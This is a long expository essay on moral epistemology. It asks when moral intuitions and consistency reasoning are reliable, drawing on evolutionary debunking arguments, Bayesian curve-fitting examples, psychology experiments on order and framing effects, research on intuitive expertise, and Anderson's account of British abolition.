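Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics* gives the example of an unfamiliar situation: donating over the internet to people far away, which no earlier generation could do. Greene suspects that the footbridge case is unfamiliar too, because violence against an innocent person is almost never the only way to achieve a much greater good. A horror of pushing people off bridges may therefore mislead someone about the footbridge case even if it has served her well all her life.

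Under Greene's rule, the nurse from the earlier example can trust her sense that a son is bullying his father into signing a form, but nobody can trust an immediate reaction to Parfit's enormous world of barely happy people. However, the rule separates trained reactions from untrained ones, not cases from principles. Deliberate reasoning about Parfit's world needs a starting premise, perhaps that more happiness is better, and people probably find that premise plausible because of familiar situations in which a few more people were happy. The rule therefore gives them a reason to doubt their verdict on Parfit's world, but no reason to trust the principle.

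Moral reactions to unfamiliar cases need not be wrong, either. In lecture slides on the rule, Butterfill compares moral reactions with people's quick sense of how objects move. That sense makes correct predictions about some things it had no chance to adapt to, such as cartoons, because it follows principles that still apply to them. Moral reactions might extend to new cases in the same way, but predictions about moving objects are much easier to check.

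Familiar reactions have a problem too, because natural selection rewarded reactions that led to more descendants, and those needn't be the morally correct ones.

### Does impartial benevolence escape?

Sidgwick never resolved the conflict between aiming at one's own greatest happiness and aiming at everyone's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution settles the conflict in favour of everyone's happiness. They start from Sharon Street's challenge to moral realism, that evolution shaped our moral beliefs and had no tendency to favour true ones. According to Hauskeller (2015), they try to show that universal benevolence survives this challenge and egoism doesn't. People who thought they had most reason to look after themselves would have tended to leave more descendants, whether or not they were right. Caring as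 much about a stranger on another continent as about oneself would have had no such advantage, so belief in universal benevolence probably didn't come from natural selection.

It doesn't follow that she got it from reason. Several religions teach people to love strangers, and by Huemer's standards culture is as suspect a source as evolution.

Kahane argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the evolutionary argument against egoism defeats itself. Benevolence requires people to promote everyone's good, so it has no practical content until someone specifies what is good or bad for people. The obvious starting point is that suffering is bad. But evolution can explain that belief at least as easily as it explains egoism, since minding pain keeps animals from walking on broken legs. If an evolutionary explanation discredits egoism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and a benevolent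 person no longer knows what to prevent.

Utilitarians may answer that anyone in pain can tell directly that pain is bad, wherever the belief came from. Kahane argues that if this belief can be saved, the argument against partiality fails. A mother could say, for instance, that it is just as plain to her that she should save her own child first. She might be wrong, but an evolutionary explanation of her belief would no longer be enough to show that.

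Crisp (2025) agrees with de Lazari-Radek and Singer that egoism is the more vulnerable view, but also considers disagreement among equally competent people and argues for a more sceptical position. The dog owner has particular reason to worry about Kahane's objection because her principle assumes that suffering is bad.

### Fitting a curve to noisy judgements

Another argument for overruling case judgements depends only on how often they are wrong, not on where they came from. Beckstead, who credits the economist Robin Hanson with the main idea, compares moral philosophy with drawing a curve through a scientist's measurements. A wiggly enough curve can pass through every point. But if the instrument is poor, the wiggles mostly follow its errors, and a straight line that misses many points will often predict better. In ethics, the measurements are intuitions and the curves are moral theories.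 The more error people expect in their intuitions, the less a theory's fit with them matters, and the more it matters how plausible the theory was beforehand.

Suppose the dog owner considers ten ways of treating animals, condemning seven and permitting three. Her principle condemns all ten, while a rival rule makes exceptions for exactly the three she permits. Assume that one of the two is correct and that each of her verdicts has the same chance of being mistaken, independently of the others. Before thinking about the cases, she considers her simple principle 20 times as likely as its rival.

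She has made three mistakes if the simple principle is correct and none if the rule with exceptions is correct. If each verdict has a 30% chance of being mistaken, each of the three disputed verdicts is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 times as likely if the exceptions are correct. Together, the three verdicts favour the exceptions by about 13 to 1. Her starting odds favoured the simple principle by more than that, so it is still 61% likely to be correct. This result depends heavily on the error rate.

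| Chance that a verdict is mistaken | How strongly the verdicts favour the exceptions | Probability that the simple principle is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 729 to 1 | 3% |
| 20% | 64 to 1 | 24% |
| 30% | 13 to 1 | 61% |
| 40% | 3.4 to 1 | 86% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 95% |

If she had initially thought the simple principle and the rule with exceptions equally likely, the rule with exceptions would have ended up more likely at every error rate below 50%. Noise in the verdicts gives more influence to whatever made her prefer the simple principle in advance, but doesn't favour that principle by itself.

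She might defend her starting odds by saying that there are 120 ways to exempt three cases out of ten, so any one list of exceptions is unlikely to be right. That counts against each list, but it doesn't show that there are no exceptions. She might say instead that moral truth is probably simple, though Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt this. Or she might say that the principle just seems right. But Beckstead counts intuitions about principles as noisy data too, so she should then ask how often such intuitions are mistaken and perhaps make her starting odds less extreme.

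The calculation also depends on her mistakes being independent. If her three permissive verdicts all come from a childhood on a farm, they should count as roughly one, and the probability of the simple principle rises from 61% to about 90%. Beckstead makes this point about philosophers who produce many variations on a single counterexample.

Shared errors can just as easily mislead her about a simple principle. Suppose her farm childhood influenced all ten verdicts, and she permits everything. The principle that people may treat animals however they like is as simple as her old one, and it fits all ten verdicts. If she assumes independent mistakes at a rate of 30%, her verdicts favour this principle by nearly 4,800 to 1. If the verdicts instead share one source with a 30% chance of being wrong, they favour it by only 7 to 3, and if that source is usually wrong about animals, they are evidence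 against the principle.

Beckstead illustrates the difficulty with two compasses. The first wavers equally to either side of north, so averaging enough readings gives north. The second wavers around some other direction, so the average of a thousand readings is about as wrong as the average of a hundred.

Some moral judgements resemble the second compass. In a study that Beckstead cites, people who considered only one programme at a time would pay about as much to prevent 9,000 people from passing a kidney stone as to prevent 90,000. A flat line fits those answers best. It is a very simple curve, but it implies that preventing another 81,000 kidney stones is worth nothing. Almost everyone who sees the two numbers side by side agrees that more kidney stones are worse, and that principle exposes the mistake. But a farmer and an animal rights campaigner can compare a sow with a dog and still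 disagree about whether the sow's suffering matters as much.

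## How well do people carry out consistency tests?

In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's moral judgements than in their own. In an argument about pigs, for example, a farmer might notice that an animal rights campaigner wears leather boots but overlook how he dotes on his own sheepdog. The researchers ran two preregistered online experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. The samples, of 814 and 1,623 people, were representative of the UK population. Both experiments found the gap, and the first also found it for judgements unrelated to morality, so it isn't specific to ethics.

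In the second experiment, they also tested three explanations:

- **Motivated reasoning.** People may not want to find fault with themselves. Psychologists think this kind of bias weakens when people have to account for their judgements, so Luptáková and colleagues varied how accountable people were. It made no difference.
- **Effort.** People did spend more time on other people's judgements than on their own, but this explained only a fraction of the gap.
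- **Limited insight.** A person knows her own reasons but has to guess at a stranger's, so his verdicts may look inconsistent when they aren't. Luptáková and colleagues treated low confidence as a sign of limited insight, and found no support for this explanation.

Most of the gap is therefore unexplained. People might protect their self-image unconsciously, in which case holding them accountable wouldn't stop them. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of insight, because someone who knows nothing about a stranger's reasons may be quite sure that he has none. If so, some of the inconsistencies people find in others aren't real. Luptáková and colleagues think the results fit the idea that consistency reasoning is a social tool that works best in conversation. The dog owner would probably learn more about her views on pigs by arguing with the campaigner than by thinking alone.

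### Comparing cases side by side

People who notice an inconsistency may still not correct it. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), researchers asked 1,313 people to rate five pairs of cases twice on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, so they counted any difference between the two cases' ratings as an inconsistency. By that standard, 62% of the pairs received inconsistent ratings the first time. The standard is strict, since the average gap across all pairs was only about one point.

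In the second round, one group again saw the cases on separate screens. A second group saw each pair together on one screen. The third group did too, but first reviewed their own earlier answers and said whether those answers were consistent.

| How people reconsidered | Average reduction in inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 23% | 38% |
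| Cases together | 38% | 52% |
| Cases together, after a prompt about consistency | 48% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together clearly helped, but only a little. The difference between 23% and 38% amounts to a Cohen's *d* of 0.27, meaning the two groups' averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The evidence that the prompt helped further is weaker. If the prompt had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 38% and 48% would still occur about 7% of the time, so the researchers didn't count it as significant. Some people admitted an inconsistency but kept it, and others removed inconsistencies they had never acknowledged.

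Even the people who saw the cases separately became more consistent. Careless answers don't easily explain this, because carelessness would also create new inconsistencies in pairs that had matched the first time. Across all five pairs, this group's average inconsistency fell from 5.11 to 3.68, out of a possible 25.

The researchers conclude that people's moral judgements shouldn't be dismissed as unreliable just because people's first responses are often flawed, since people improve them when given another chance. But "improve" only means "make more consistent", and anyone who kept two different ratings may have disagreed with the researchers that the cases were equivalent.

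Comparing cases can also change people's verdicts. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) presented people with the two trolley cases. When people consider only one of the cases, most approve of using the switch but not of pushing the man. When people considered both together, they tended to reject both acts. They became consistent by rejecting the use of the switch, whereas Singer would have had them approve of pushing.

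Whether this made them more accurate depends on which acts really are permissible. Take someone who starts with the majority's verdicts and then changes her mind about the switch:

| If the truth is that ... | Correct verdicts before | Correct verdicts after |
|---|---|---|
| using the switch is fine and pushing is wrong | 2 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |
| both are fine | 1 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 |
| both are wrong | 1 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |

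She does better only if diverting the trolley is wrong. Many philosophers think it isn't, and on their view, comparing the cases led her to make a mistake.

When later experiments by Barak-Corren and colleagues required people to choose between two harmful actions, people preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive. So people's rejection of both trolley acts may have depended partly on being allowed to do nothing. The researchers also warn that judging cases together could polarise people, presumably because one person may resolve the clash by rejecting both acts and another by accepting both.

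### Does a counterexample change anyone's mind?

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether a single case can turn non-philosophers against a principle. The principle was that in life-or-death situations, people should always "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with it, but almost everyone also condemns a surgeon who kills one person and uses the organs to save several others.

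In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. The last story was about the surgeon for some of them and had no moral content for others. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider with no numbers, so that they would find it hard to repeat their answer later. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. Those who had read about the surgeon agreed with it less, with medium to large effects both immediately (*d* = 0.79) and after the delay (*d* = 0.59).

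A second experiment, which 117 people completed, gave the same results. It also included people who didn't rate the principle until the six hours were up. If we picked at random one of these people who had read about the surgeon and one who hadn't, there was a 67% chance that the one who hadn't would agree with the principle more. If reading the story had no effect, the chance would be 50%. Nobody had asked these people about the principle when they read the story, so they were unlikely to be just trying to look consistent.

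About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment dropped out before the second part, although their immediate ratings were similar to those of the people who stayed. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so Horne and colleagues inferred from the difference between groups that people had changed their minds. They acknowledge that some people may not have realised at first that "whatever means necessary" includes killing. For those people, the story may have clarified what the principle meant.

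A strict utilitarian would say these people revised the wrong belief. The experiments show only whether people tend to give up the principle, at least in cases this gruesome.

### What students learn from ethics classes

Changing what someone eats is harder than getting them to move a slider. Kumar and May describe an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, published in 2020. The researchers randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study either an argument against eating meat from factory farms or an argument for giving to charity. They paid the students in meal vouchers, which let them track what the students bought at the campus dining hall. In the following weeks, students who had studied the argument about meat bought slightly more meatless meals than the others. The same researchers published a replication in 2023.

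The effect was small, but it is striking that a philosophical argument changed what students bought for lunch at all. It is less clear that consistency was responsible. The argument relies on a principle about causing pain and on the factual premise that factory farms cause a lot of it, and some students may have responded to what they learned about farms.

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, tried to find out what about a philosophy course changes people's minds. They compared 137 students taking introductory moral philosophy at Princeton with 62 students who weren't. At the start and end of the semester, the students gave their views on issues such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty. On the twelve issues the course covered, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter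 of a point further on a seven-point scale than the other students' views. This counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show that they came to agree with each other.

The students also rated how much each judgement relied on intuition and on deliberation. Philosophy students' views changed more when they came to rely less on intuition. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence rather than a change of view. The students were reporting on their own thinking and had chosen the course themselves, so the results don't establish what caused these changes. They suggest that people may change their minds because they have started to distrust an intuition, and that extra reasoning may mostly make them more confident in whatever view they hold.

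Professional ethicists have much more practice at moral reasoning than most people, but they don't always act on it. Schwitzgebel and others found that they were no more likely than comparable academics to return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. The main exception was eating meat. Kumar and May reply that ethicists don't spend much time thinking about library books, and may be better at thinking about the questions they study.

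### The order in which cases arrive

A person who tests her views has to start with some case, and which case she starts with can affect her conclusions. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published an experiment in which they varied the order of cases like the footbridge and the switch. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of such studies, the participants included 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people from outside universities. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) reports that people who read the footbridge case first rated using the switch about half a point worse, on a seven-point scale, than people who read the switch case first. They were also more likely to rate pushing the man and using the switch the same. Philosophers showed the effect too. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman concluded that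 philosophers' biases persist despite training, expertise and reflection.

The online review compares the effect to a ratchet, because people seem willing to make their later verdicts stricter but not more lenient. Suppose one philosopher reads the pushing case first and condemns pushing. She then sees little difference in the switch case, so she condemns using the switch as well. Her colleague reads the switch case first and approves of using the switch, but still condemns pushing.

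Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers about general principles, and the order of the cases had influenced those answers too. One relevant principle is the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The colleague who approved of the switch and condemned pushing can use this doctrine to explain why her verdicts differ. The philosopher who condemned both acts doesn't need it. Each has a principle that fits her verdicts, so both would pass a consistency test, but neither could learn from it that she would hold the other view if the cases had come in a different order.

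Kumar and May interpret order effects as a result of consistency reasoning, so they don't think the effects are irrational. On their interpretation, people who have just decided that it is wrong to sacrifice one person for five on the footbridge infer that it must also be wrong at the switch. Rehren and Blunden point out that psychologists have offered other explanations. One is that people treat a case as new evidence, and that the footbridge changes their beliefs more than the switch does. Another is that the first case draws attention to a pattern of causes and effects, which people then see in the next case. But if Kumar and May are right, the order effect is an even greater worry for anyone who relies on consistency, because reasoning consistently would itself make people's verdicts depend on which case they happened to see first.

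How much this matters depends partly on the size of the effect, and half a point on a seven-point scale is small. The online review also found signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive results, though its author thinks the effect is probably real. Some verdicts hardly change. For example, whichever story comes first is unlikely to persuade anyone that murder for fun is acceptable.

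Wording can matter more. Researchers described the same trolley choice in terms of either the people who would die or the people who would be saved, and found quite large differences in responses, in samples of 361 and 60 people. But in studies outside ethics, some effects of this kind disappeared when people got a fuller description of the problem. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, asked 389 people in the UK which groups of patients should get priority for treatment, and found no robust effect of changing what participants took to be the status quo.

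Philosophers disagree about whether such effects make moral intuitions unreliable. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that they don't, because most people would give the same verdict however the case was presented. James Andow replied that the presentation can also change how strongly people feel about a verdict, and that this is a problem for philosophers even if the verdict stays the same.

Both sides may be paying too much attention to framing. Suppose that 70% of people approve of an act if they read one case beforehand, and 50% approve if they read another. If the act is permissible, 30% of the first group and 50% of the second are wrong, or 40% on average. If it isn't, 60% are wrong on average. So at least 40% of the verdicts are mistaken, assuming there is a right answer. But the 20-point shift contributes little to that figure, most of which comes from disagreement within each group.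 A shift from 100% to 80% would be just as large, but compatible with an average error rate of only 10%.

A small framing effect isn't good evidence of accuracy either, because people who share a prejudice may reach the same verdicts regardless of the order in which they read the cases.

### Has consistency reasoning caused moral progress?

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that consistency reasoning helped bring about some of the great moral changes in history, including the abolition of slavery and greater equality for women. On their account, people first learn more about those they have excluded or mistreated, and then find they can't justify treating them differently.

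Kumar and May apply this to gay rights. Sexual orientation is relatively easy to hide, and gay people are born into every kind of family, so many straight people discovered that someone they already loved or admired was gay. They could then reason that if nothing was wrong with that person, nothing was wrong with gay strangers either. According to research that Kumar and May cite, anti-gay bias fell by 33% in about a decade.

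Rehren and Blunden reply that the evidence doesn't show that reasoning caused such changes. As far as they can find, Kumar and Campbell cite only three papers to support their claim that consistency reasoning changes people's beliefs, all about order effects in trolley cases. Even if consistency reasoning fully explained those effects, a shift of half a point is far smaller than going from believing that slavery is just to believing it is unjust. Small shifts could add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted, but nobody has good data on either. Horne and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence over six hours, but moral revolutions take decades. Rehren also reviewed experiments in which researchers encouraged people to reflect or made reflection harder, and most found no significant effect on moral judgements.

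The historical cases are hard to interpret for other reasons. To show that knowing gay people made straight people more tolerant, and did so through reasoning, researchers would need to establish several things:

- The same individuals who learned more also became more tolerant. Both things can become more common in a country without happening to the same people.
- The learning came first. People may be more willing to come out to friends who already seem tolerant.
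- Nothing else, such as education, a more open personality or pressure to conform, caused both.
- The change came about through reasoning. Studies of contact between social groups suggest that it reduces prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more empathetic, and that knowledge matters less.

Other philosophers, such as Elizabeth Anderson in her work on abolition, put more weight on causes of moral change other than argument. Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that people knew the arguments against duelling, slavery and footbinding well before those practices ended.

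Kumar and May answer that arguments take a long time to work, and work best between people who trust each other. Their example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, which is notorious for picketing funerals with hateful signs. She left in 2012 after long discussions with people she had befriended on Twitter, and says she might never have changed her views without their arguments. That is plausible, but Kumar and May warn that people can't easily tell by introspection whether reasoning or emotion changed their minds. Phelps-Roper also credits her friends' kindness, which makes it harder to tell how much the arguments alone changed her mind.

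Rehren and Blunden think the evidence so far shouldn't change anyone's mind, in either direction, about whether reasoning contributed to moral progress. This seems right for the historical cases. The meal voucher experiment is better evidence that moral arguments can change behaviour, because students were randomly assigned the argument they studied, but the effect was a modest change in what some of them had for lunch.

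Even if historians could show that consistency reasoning helped to end slavery, that would not show it is reliable. Kumar and May deliberately choose examples that almost everyone now regards as progress. To estimate how often the method leads people to the right verdict, we would also need to count the times it led them to a wrong one. For example, a father who realises that he smacks only one of his two sons might start smacking both, and a list of moral revolutions would not include cases like his.

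## What makes an evidence-based moral intuition reliable, and can ethics supply the evidence?

A father who starts smacking both his sons to be consistent may still learn from what happens next. One boy might start hiding from him, or the other might tell a teacher. A parent who has seen such reactions often enough may come to feel that smacking is wrong before he can say why. Whether he should trust that feeling depends on how he acquired it.

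### When to trust an expert's hunch

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how they expected to disagree about intuition and mostly didn't. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In 2009 the two psychologists concluded that intuitive skill develops only under two conditions:

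- The environment is regular, meaning that there are stable links between cues a person could notice and what happens later.
- The person has had a chance to learn those links, through long practice and feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

One of their examples is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Both conditions held because infections have early signs and the nurses soon found out whether they had been right. A stock trader has no such reliable cues in public information, however long he works, because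 if they existed, share prices would already reflect them.

People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together rather than how good it is. So the dog owner will probably feel surer of her moral claims once they are consistent, whether or not they are true.

Consistency did improve accuracy in one study that Kahneman and Klein discuss. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula describing how much weight they gave to each part of the test. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no extra information, but it applied the same weights every time.

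The ethics committee member who settled her contradictions by tossing a coin gained nothing. She might have done better by applying her own usual standards to every case, as Goldberg's formulas did. But this would help only if those standards were better than chance, since applying a bigot's usual standards to every case would only make the bigotry more consistent. Goldberg could check whether the standards were better than chance because the patients had independent diagnoses.

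### What the nurse can learn on the ward

The surgical nurse's experience meets both conditions fairly well when she judges whether a son is pressuring his father, because pressure shows in glances and short answers and she can ask the patient about it. Her experience doesn't meet them for the principle behind her verdict, that a hospital shouldn't operate on a patient who consented under pressure.

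Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is uneven like this. In 1992 James Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well, such as livestock judges, and professions in which they perform badly, such as court judges. Nurses were on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

Even about pressure, the nurse's feedback is incomplete, because she investigates only when she is suspicious. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are under pressure, and she suspects 15 patients and is right about 10. She learns that two-thirds of her suspicions were correct, but not that she missed the other 10 patients under pressure, half of the total. To find this out, she would have to question some of the patients who don't worry her.

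The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment wicked when its feedback is misleading. His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so the ones he suspected did fall ill, which seemed to confirm his hunches. The nurse could make a similar mistake if she asked the patient, in a worried voice, whether he was quite sure his son wasn't pushing him into this, because the question itself might make a contented man start to wonder.

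### Can people learn morality from experience?

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that people learn to make moral judgements much as they learn to find their way around. A rat that explores a maze builds a mental map of it. When the rat rests, activity in its brain runs through possible routes, including short cuts it has never taken. Railton thinks people also build models of their social world, and correct them when their expectations fail. These models represent who helps, who harms, and what it is like to be helped or harmed. On his view, a moral intuition is the conscious result of a lot of unconscious processing, like a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical.

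Much of his evidence comes from young children. Infants who watch a puppet struggle up a hill prefer a puppet who helps it over one who pushes it back. By eight months, they prefer a puppet who hinders one that has hindered another. At three or four, children treat moral wrongs as more serious than breaches of social rules, and resist treating an adult's new rule as a reason to hurt someone. From about six, a few children in meat-eating families become vegetarians. They mention animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do, so they seem to have reached the dog owner's verdict on pigs without copying anyone at home.

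This is good evidence that children do more than absorb what adults tell them, but weaker evidence that their judgements are correct. Railton counts judgements as moral if they are impartial, general, consistent, independent of authority, concerned with harm and benefit, and able to guide thought and action. He chose these criteria because rival moral theories share them, so he doesn't have to say which theory is right. Two people could make judgements that meet all six criteria and still disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others, argues that philosophers who appeal to moral intuitions still have to give reasons for trusting them, however sophisticated the learning behind them is.

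In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) says he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis. Greene thinks learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has good data and a good trainer. Good data are cases that resemble those the learner will face later. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not when ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer, which needn't be a person, gives feedback that matches the learner's values.

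Greene's requirements are close to Kahneman and Klein's, but his second one involves values. A blood test shows whether an infant is infected, regardless of anyone's values. In ethics, the feedback has to be right about what matters. Greene retells Railton's example of a defence lawyer who senses that she isn't reaching the jury, drops her detached manner and wins the case. Past verdicts can train her sense of what persuades a jury, but they don't show which of her clients deserved to go free.

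### How far does a rule reach?

Children often learn moral rules from examples, which rarely show where a rule stops. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues suggest in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people use the size principle, which also helps explain how they learn words. Under this principle, when two hypotheses fit the examples, the narrower one is more likely to be right, and increasingly so as examples accumulate.

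Suppose a child hears about four people who broke a rule, all by causing some harm. She wonders whether the rule forbids only causing the harm or also letting it happen. If it forbids both, and half of all violations are failures to prevent harm, the chance that all four examples involve causing it is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. If the rule forbids only causing harm, that chance is 1. The examples favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1.

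People in Nichols and colleagues' experiments did generalise narrowly. *Learning social rules* (2016) reports that those who studied examples of acts that caused an outcome extended the rule to similar acts, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. Ayars and Nichols note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) that a single example was enough. One example gives odds of only 2 to 1 in the calculation above, so something else must have contributed. It could be an innate bias, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have already learned that most rules are about acts, so they expect a new rule to be about acts too.

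If they are right, the common intuition that causing harm is worse than allowing it may partly come from sound statistical reasoning. But that reasoning is about which rule other people follow. As a child, the dog owner might have heard adults scold someone for hurting an animal on five occasions, and each time the animal was a dog or a cat. If half of such scoldings would have involved farm animals under a broader rule, her evidence favoured a pets-only rule by 32 to 1. She was probably right about the rule her neighbours followed, but the scoldings gave her no evidence about whether they were right to leave pigs out of it.

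Her inference also assumed that adults were equally likely to notice and punish every kind of violation. If nobody could see into the pig sheds, the lack of scolding was poor evidence even of what the neighbours' rule was.

### What could count as feedback?

For her intuitions to be right about pigs, and not just about the neighbours, she needs some other source of correction. Consequences are the obvious one, but if a surgeon operates on a man who was bullied into agreeing, the operation may save his life, and a nurse who learned only from medical results would learn to keep quiet. A utilitarian and a Kantian could agree on every consequence and still draw different lessons. The utilitarian could say that she should also consider other results, such as whether patients still trust the hospital, while the Kantian would say that the man's consent mattered whatever happened afterwards.

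Complaints are more direct, since the patient may later say his son forced him to sign. Yet many victims can't complain, or don't dare to. A sow kept in a stall can squeal in distress, but she can't object to the principle that allows farmers to keep her there. People also complain about losing privileges they should never have had. When Britain abolished slavery, Parliament gave the slave owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing.

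Regret has a similar weakness. A person who regrets an action has learned that it conflicts with something she cares about, but she may care about the wrong things. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he was raised to believe that doing so is theft. If he had treated his guilt as reliable feedback, he would have turned Jim in.

### Slavery and the test of practice

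Whole societies can also try out a moral idea. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends this approach in a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, with Britain's abolition of slavery as her case study. Anderson, a pragmatist, thinks people test a moral principle by living by it and seeing whether it solves the problems it was meant to solve and whether they can accept the results.

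She distrusts a priori moral reasoning by people with power. Because they can ignore other people's objections, they easily mistake what suits them for what is right, and skill in argument may only help them defend the mistake. The Golden Rule, perhaps the best-known consistency test, shows how this can happen. In 1822 Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, answered critics who thought the rule condemned slavery. Furman said that a father may want his son to obey him, but this doesn't mean he should obey his son. He read the rule, consistently, as requiring a master only to treat his slaves as he could reasonably wish to be treated if he were a slave.

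Anderson puts more trust in contention, meaning the ways people press their claims on others, from arguments and petitions to strikes and revolts. British campaigners collected hundreds of thousands of signatures and boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of them joined a rising that began at Christmas 1831. They set fire to estates, which made it hard for planters to keep believing that their slaves were content. Parliament voted for abolition less than two years after the rising began.

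Emancipation also tested predictions in practice. Slavery's defenders had said that freed people would turn violent and refuse to work, but there was no wave of revenge, and many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves wherever they could get land. Sugar production fell sharply in Jamaica, which disappointed abolitionists who had promised that free labour would be more profitable. Britain still didn't bring slavery back. For Anderson, this is how a society learns. People found that they could live without an institution that many of them had thought indispensable.

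The effects of contention are hard to separate from those of argument, just as it is hard to show that consistency reasoning caused moral progress. Contention can also serve bad causes, as it did in the 1950s when white segregationists in the American South organised economic boycotts against black people who demanded their rights. Contention is most likely to correct a moral mistake when it comes from people whose interests the prevailing view has left out, but identifying those people already takes some moral judgement.

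### The missing premise

A sceptic could say that the trial of emancipation taught people only about sugar and public order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* gives a simpler example of the same point. A demolition chief is about to blow up a factory when a thermal monitor shows that somebody is probably inside. He should obviously stop, but that conclusion requires a bridging premise as well as the reading, such as that he shouldn't do something that will violently kill an innocent person.

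Most philosophers accept that moral conclusions need at least one moral premise, but they disagree about where such premises come from. As *Moral Experience* explains, a rationalist thinks we learn from experience only how non-moral features are arranged in the actual world, and that reason supplies the rest. A moral empiricist thinks experience of particular situations can reveal moral truths that nobody could reach by reasoning alone.

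In the case of slavery, both sides often accepted the premise. Planters had claimed that slavery was necessary to prevent chaos, which implies that they would need another excuse if it wasn't. When emancipation didn't bring chaos, that excuse failed by their own standards. But even if the freed people had rioted and every colony had gone bankrupt, hardly anyone today would conclude that slavery was acceptable. So emancipation tested a defence of slavery, but not the principle that nobody may own another person.

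A pragmatist can reply that science has gaps of this kind too. Railton recalls David Hume's point that beliefs about causes go beyond anything we have observed, just as moral beliefs do. However often bread has nourished us, it doesn't follow logically that the next loaf will. But someone with false beliefs about bread is likely to be surprised by experience, whereas a planter who thought that the happiness of black people didn't matter could watch them prosper without seeing anything that contradicted his view.

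### The calibration problem

In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins compared intuition with Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, a sceptic could suspect that the telescope had produced them. Galileo could answer by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to look. Cummins argued that philosophers can't check their intuitions this way. They would need independent access to the answers to tell whether their intuitions are accurate, and with that access they wouldn't need the intuitions.

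The second half of his argument is too quick, since the nurse often gets her independent answer only after the patient has signed. The first half is harder to answer, because it applies to her belief that consent under pressure isn't good enough.

Galileo checked his telescope on Earth before trusting what it showed of the moon. People could likewise check their moral intuitions on undisputed questions before trusting them on disputed ones, but nearly everyone would pass. The dog owner and a pig farmer could both correctly answer a hundred questions about torturing children and murdering strangers for fun, and still disagree about the sow. Besides, we seem to know the answers to the undisputed questions by intuition too.

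Another reply is that Cummins asks for too much. Railton points out that infants have to trust their senses and memory before they have any evidence that either is reliable, since they couldn't collect evidence otherwise. Children later become more discriminating, and some give weight to a person who contradicts what they thought they saw. Moral intuition may deserve the same initial trust. But sight and touch can correct each other, and it is less clear what could correct a moral intuition. Testimony from the people an act affects may be the closest thing, when they can give it.

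Inconsistency can also show that an intuition is unreliable, even if nobody knows the right answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People preferred the certain option by three to one. Other people, given the same options worded in terms of deaths, preferred the gamble by about three to one.

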